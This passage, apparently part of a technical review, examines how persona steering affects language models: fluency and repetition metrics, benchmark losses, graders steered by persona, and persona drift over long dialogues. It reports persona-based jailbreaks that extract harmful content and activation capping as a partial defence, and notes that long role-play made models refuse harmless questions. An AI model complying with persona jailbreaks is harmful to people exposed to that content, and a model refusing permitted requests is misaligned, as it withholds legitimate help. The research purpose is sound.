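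Caricature is the easiest of these to mistake for success. Lu and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B away from its assistant default while it played the role of a debugger. With moderate steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, but with stronger steering it said, "I'm a coder, and I pray to the god of the code". That sentence is fluent and nothing like the assistant, so it could score well on both coherence and role-play.

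### What a coherence score misses

The minimum coherence thresholds used to compare steering vectors would accept "They eat mice" because the sentence is intelligible. A judge that reads one reply at a time can't detect that a hundred replies start with the same word, or that the character sounded different ten turns earlier. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) read answers from steered models and found invented evidence, leaked planning notes and contradictions. Many such faults are easy to miss in fluent prose.

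Perplexity is a more mechanical check on fluency. For a reply of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid \text{prompt},\,y_{<i})\Big)$$

where $p$ comes from the unsteered model. A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 10%. Broken grammar raises it, but so does any unusual voice, including a convincing child's. The fair comparison is therefore with good in-character replies, not with the assistant's.

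Repetition has the opposite effect. Once a text is stuck in a loop, the model may give each next word a probability of 95%, and the perplexity falls to about 1.05, which looks excellent. Repetition therefore needs its own measure:

$$\text{repetition rate} = 1-\frac{\text{number of different } k\text{-word sequences}}{\text{number of all } k\text{-word sequences}}$$

A reply consisting of "grass and" six times contains 11 two-word sequences but only two different ones, so its repetition rate is 82%. Four-word sequences work better on real text because ordinary prose reuses many word pairs. Calculating the rate over a batch of replies also reveals stock phrases that no single reply repeats.

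Neither measure shows whether the model has kept its abilities. To check this, the operator should give it the same factual questions, reasoning problems and instructions unrelated to the persona, such as "answer in two sentences", with and without steering.

### Ten personalities on six ability tests

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how NPTI, the method that edits MLP neurons, affects a model's capabilities. They raised and lowered each Big Five trait to create ten personas, and tested them on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The six benchmarks covered instruction following (IFEval), knowledge (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), multi-step reasoning (BBH and MuSR) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

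On the four models of similar size, every persona lowered the BBH score. Lowering extraversion reduced it the most, by 39.5 points from an unsteered average of about 62%. Across all models and tests, the high version of a trait usually scored better than the low one, by an average of 11.2 points for openness, 10.4 for extraversion, 6.5 for agreeableness and 5.8 for conscientiousness. For neuroticism, the low version scored 1.9 points higher.

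Each of the ten personas raised the average IFEval score by 11 to 15 points. The careless persona gained as well as the conscientious one, so the traits themselves can hardly be the reason. The unsteered scores also look low. Qwen2.5-14B followed 41.4% of the prompts here, whereas Dong and colleagues measured 66.9% on their version of the test, although the prompts were laid out differently and the figures aren't strictly comparable. These results don't give an operator good reason to expect NPTI to improve instruction following.

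Within the Qwen family, the effects on the reasoning benchmarks BBH and GSM8K were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, while the effects on IFEval stayed large. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning is more robust in larger models. Alternatively, the same edit may have produced a weaker persona in the larger model. Comparing the sizes at equal trait scores would distinguish between these explanations.

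The paper also proposes picking a persona for each question as a remedy. The software finds the most similar question in a reference set and recommends all the personas that solved it. A recommendation counts as correct if any of these personas solves the new question. By this measure, accuracy on MuSR was 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for the best fixed setting. However, five personas that are each right half the time, independently, would score 97%, and a user would still have to choose one of their answers. Even with this generous scoring, the method did slightly worse than the unsteered Llama-3-8B on BBH and GSM8K.

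### Steered pupils and steered graders

Wu and Henriksson tested steered models on short written answers. They added mean-difference vectors for seven traits, in both directions, at a middle layer of each of three models. Each version of a model wrote ten answers to each of ten school tasks in science and English, and GPT-5.2 marked them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Average change when steered towards a trait | Largest drop | Significant effects, of 14 |
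|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.172 | 0.420 (humorous) | 13 |
| gpt-oss-20b | In between | 0.443 (evil) | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.021 | 0.063 (hallucinating) | 0 |

On Qwen3-4B, steering away from each of the seven traits lowered the scores too. Even the vectors for "factual" and "serious" made the answers worse. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from disturbing the activations at all.

Steering barely lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's scores, but this is weak evidence that large models tolerate steering. The researchers used the same coefficient, c = 2, for all three models and didn't rescale the vectors for each one. The large model may therefore have been steered less, and the scores wouldn't reveal this because they measure the quality of the answers, not the strength of the trait.

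Performance worsened more on English tasks than on science tasks. On Qwen3-4B, the average change was 0.261 for English and 0.070 for science. On Qwen3-32B, it was 0.105 for English and 0.010 for science. Part of that elevenfold difference is probably noise, because each task had only ten answers and no effects were significant. The Qwen3-4B result is more convincing. A persona can influence the choice of evidence and argument in an essay on censorship, whereas a question about cell membranes has a fixed answer, so an operator who tests only with factual questions could miss most of the damage.

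Wu and Henriksson also had the steered models mark 4,500 answers. Models steered towards "evil" or "impolite" marked more harshly, and those steered towards "good" or "optimistic" marked more leniently. The average mark moved by at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, but on gpt-oss-20b, steering away from evil raised it by 0.233 from a baseline of 0.525. If a tutor model is steered to be kind, it is better to have an unsteered copy do the marking.

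### Mistakes that belong to the persona

A lower score can be intended. The six-year-old persona, for example, should fail a question about the melting point of iron. To tell wanted from unwanted loss, the operator can divide the test into three sets: things the child shouldn't know; things she should know, such as the colour of grass; and requests that hardly depend on knowledge, such as naming two animals. Scores should fall on the first set and hold steady on the other two. When the strong student persona lost accuracy at high contrast strengths, it failed a test of the second kind, on things it should have known.

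The type of mistake matters as well. A weak pupil who adds ½ and ⅓ may well answer ⅖, by adding the numerators and denominators separately. The answer "Teddy" is equally wrong, but a teacher would learn nothing from it. Wu and Henriksson treat their steered answers as a simulated class, and their data set includes answers from real pupils. Comparing the mistakes in the two would show how realistic the simulated class is.

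It's harder to say which losses in ability fit a personality trait such as neuroticism. Chen and colleagues compared their results with predictions from psychology and found the same direction in 14 of 19 cases, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But a match in direction doesn't justify the size of an effect, and introversion doesn't explain a loss of 39.5 points on a reasoning test.

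### Switching back to the plain model

If a persona weakens reasoning, one remedy is to use it for only part of the answer. *Persona Switch* builds a solution step by step, where a step usually ends at a blank line. The model writes the next step twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a role-play prompt. For each version, the software averages the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens:

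$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(p_j^{(1)}-p_j^{(2)}\big)$$

It keeps the version with the larger $G$, which indicates greater certainty in word choice, and generation under both prompts continues from that version. For example, if the plain step has an average gap of 0.7 and the role-played step has 0.6, it keeps the plain step.

The table gives the average accuracy on five reasoning tests.

| Model | Plain prompt | Role-play prompt | Random switching | Persona Switch |
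|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.0% | 35.9% | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 57.6% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.7% | 67.6% | 71.5% | 74.5% |

Role-play prompting alone lowered the average score on all three models, so prompting has side effects too. Switching at random raised the Llama models' scores one to two points above the plain prompt, and choosing by confidence added another three or four. Switching worked best by step. On the AQuA algebra questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 44.9% when it switched by step, 41.7% by token and 38.6% when it chose between two complete answers.

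The study measures only accuracy, not whether the output still sounds like the character. Half the steps could come from the model without the persona, so a pirate character might stop talking like a pirate partway through a calculation. The method suits personas that are meant to be competent, on tasks where the reader cares mostly about the answer.

### How personas fade

All the tests so far use single replies, but many personas have to last for a whole conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of Llama-2-70B-chat talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" or an instruction to be full of joy. At each round, they replaced the partner's message with a test question and used a small program to check the answer. They then continued the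 original conversation without the test question, so the test didn't affect it.

Within eight rounds, the models followed their own prompts much less and had begun to follow their partner's. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, the researchers watched one attention head and saw the share of attention on the system prompt drop with every new turn, though it stayed nearly level within a turn. Their remedy, split-softmax, raises that share π to a power $k$ between 0 and 1:

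$$\pi' = \pi^{k}$$

With $k=0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the rest of the conversation shares the remaining 80%.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before user messages and with classifier-free guidance, the form of prompt contrast that leaves the system prompt out of the second pass. They tuned all three methods to lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about the same amount. Guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly later. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse towards the end. The comparison used only five system prompts, one of them a character, and a model that is now old. Split-softmax also did little for Llama 3.1 8B in later tests reported in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

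A likely reason guidance declines is that both passes read the same history. If the child persona has already given three adult answers, those answers make a fourth more probable under either prompt. Subtracting one set of logits from the other removes their influence from the difference, but they still influence the reply.

Newer models still lose their personas, though more slowly. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the roles of eight fictional characters and kept each conversation going for over 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others were ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. The characters faded in both, but faster when the user wanted practical help. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the characters from the model without a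 persona had fallen by 41%. Larger models lost less, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

The interviews also made models more likely to refuse harmless questions. At the start, Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, explained how to stage a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds it refused. An operator who tests only the first reply would miss this change.

Much of the recent work on the problem changes the model's weights. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for staying consistent throughout a dialogue. *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a short summary of a character and trains it to imitate its own responses when given the full profile.

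### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues studied the opposite drift, away from the assistant default. They define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the roles, so a reply's position on the axis measures how assistant-like it is. They then had three language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the models under test, which had no system prompt. The tested models stayed near the default when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness.

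The latest user message predicted a reply's position on the axis fairly well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation. This helps reconcile the two kinds of drift, because practical requests move any persona towards the assistant, while emotional ones can move the model away from it. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B was playing a broker of illegal information, but after several ordinary requests for explanations it returned to the assistant's range and refused half the time to help with a fake passport.

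To keep the assistant in place, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position τ on the axis $v$:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

If $v$ has length 1 and τ is 3, an activation at position 1 is raised to 3, and one at position 5 stays at 5. Unlike a constant steering vector, this edit does nothing when the model is already behaving as intended. The researchers applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers.

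This activation capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to extract harmful content, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same tests, so the trade-off may be slightly worse on new ones. Without capping, the persona prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a 60% cut.

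The published version would make matters worse for an assigned character, since it pulls the model towards the assistant. Replacing the minimum in the formula with a maximum turns the floor into a ceiling, which might stop a model playing a villain or a child from sliding back to the default. Lu and colleagues mention this variant but use the floor in their experiments. The prompt would still have to specify the character, because a ceiling would not.

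### Decoding-time steering over many turns

The 2024 experiment with classifier-free guidance is still the closest thing to a test of decoding-time persona steering over many turns. There seems to be no published test of whether newer methods, such as PDD, can maintain a persona through a long conversation. The dialogues in CharacterEval are already in character, so the model never has to recover from its own earlier lapses.

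Some newer evidence on rules comes from *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026), which combines prompt contrast at α = 2 with a small trained network that scores how well each candidate token fits the system prompt. The paper tests this combination on Qwen2.5-1.5B in multi-turn conversations where the user's instructions either agree or conflict with the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts the model followed completely.

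| Method | Instructions agree | Instructions conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.7 | 6.5 |
| OPAD | 34.4 | 6.1 |
| SyRuP | 49.4 | 25.0 |

OPAD, which relies on contrast alone, helped when the instructions agreed but not when they conflicted. SyRuP did better, perhaps because of its trained network, although its strong contrast could also have contributed. It still failed three times out of four when the user gave a conflicting instruction, but the model was very small, and a rule is easier to check than a character.

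An operator who wants a persona to last therefore has to run her own test. She can write a conversation of 30 or more turns that mixes small talk with the practical requests her users will make. At the start and after every five turns, she asks the same few questions in a copy of the conversation. *SPASM* (2026) uses questions such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" and measures how far the meaning of each answer has moved from the first one. Because that distance doesn't distinguish improvement from decline, she should also score the answers for the trait and run the control questions. She can compare the results with a parallel conversation without the persona to see whether the character is turning into the assistant or into something else. If the persona fades, the simplest repair to try is repeating its description before the user's messages, though this makes the prompt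 longer.
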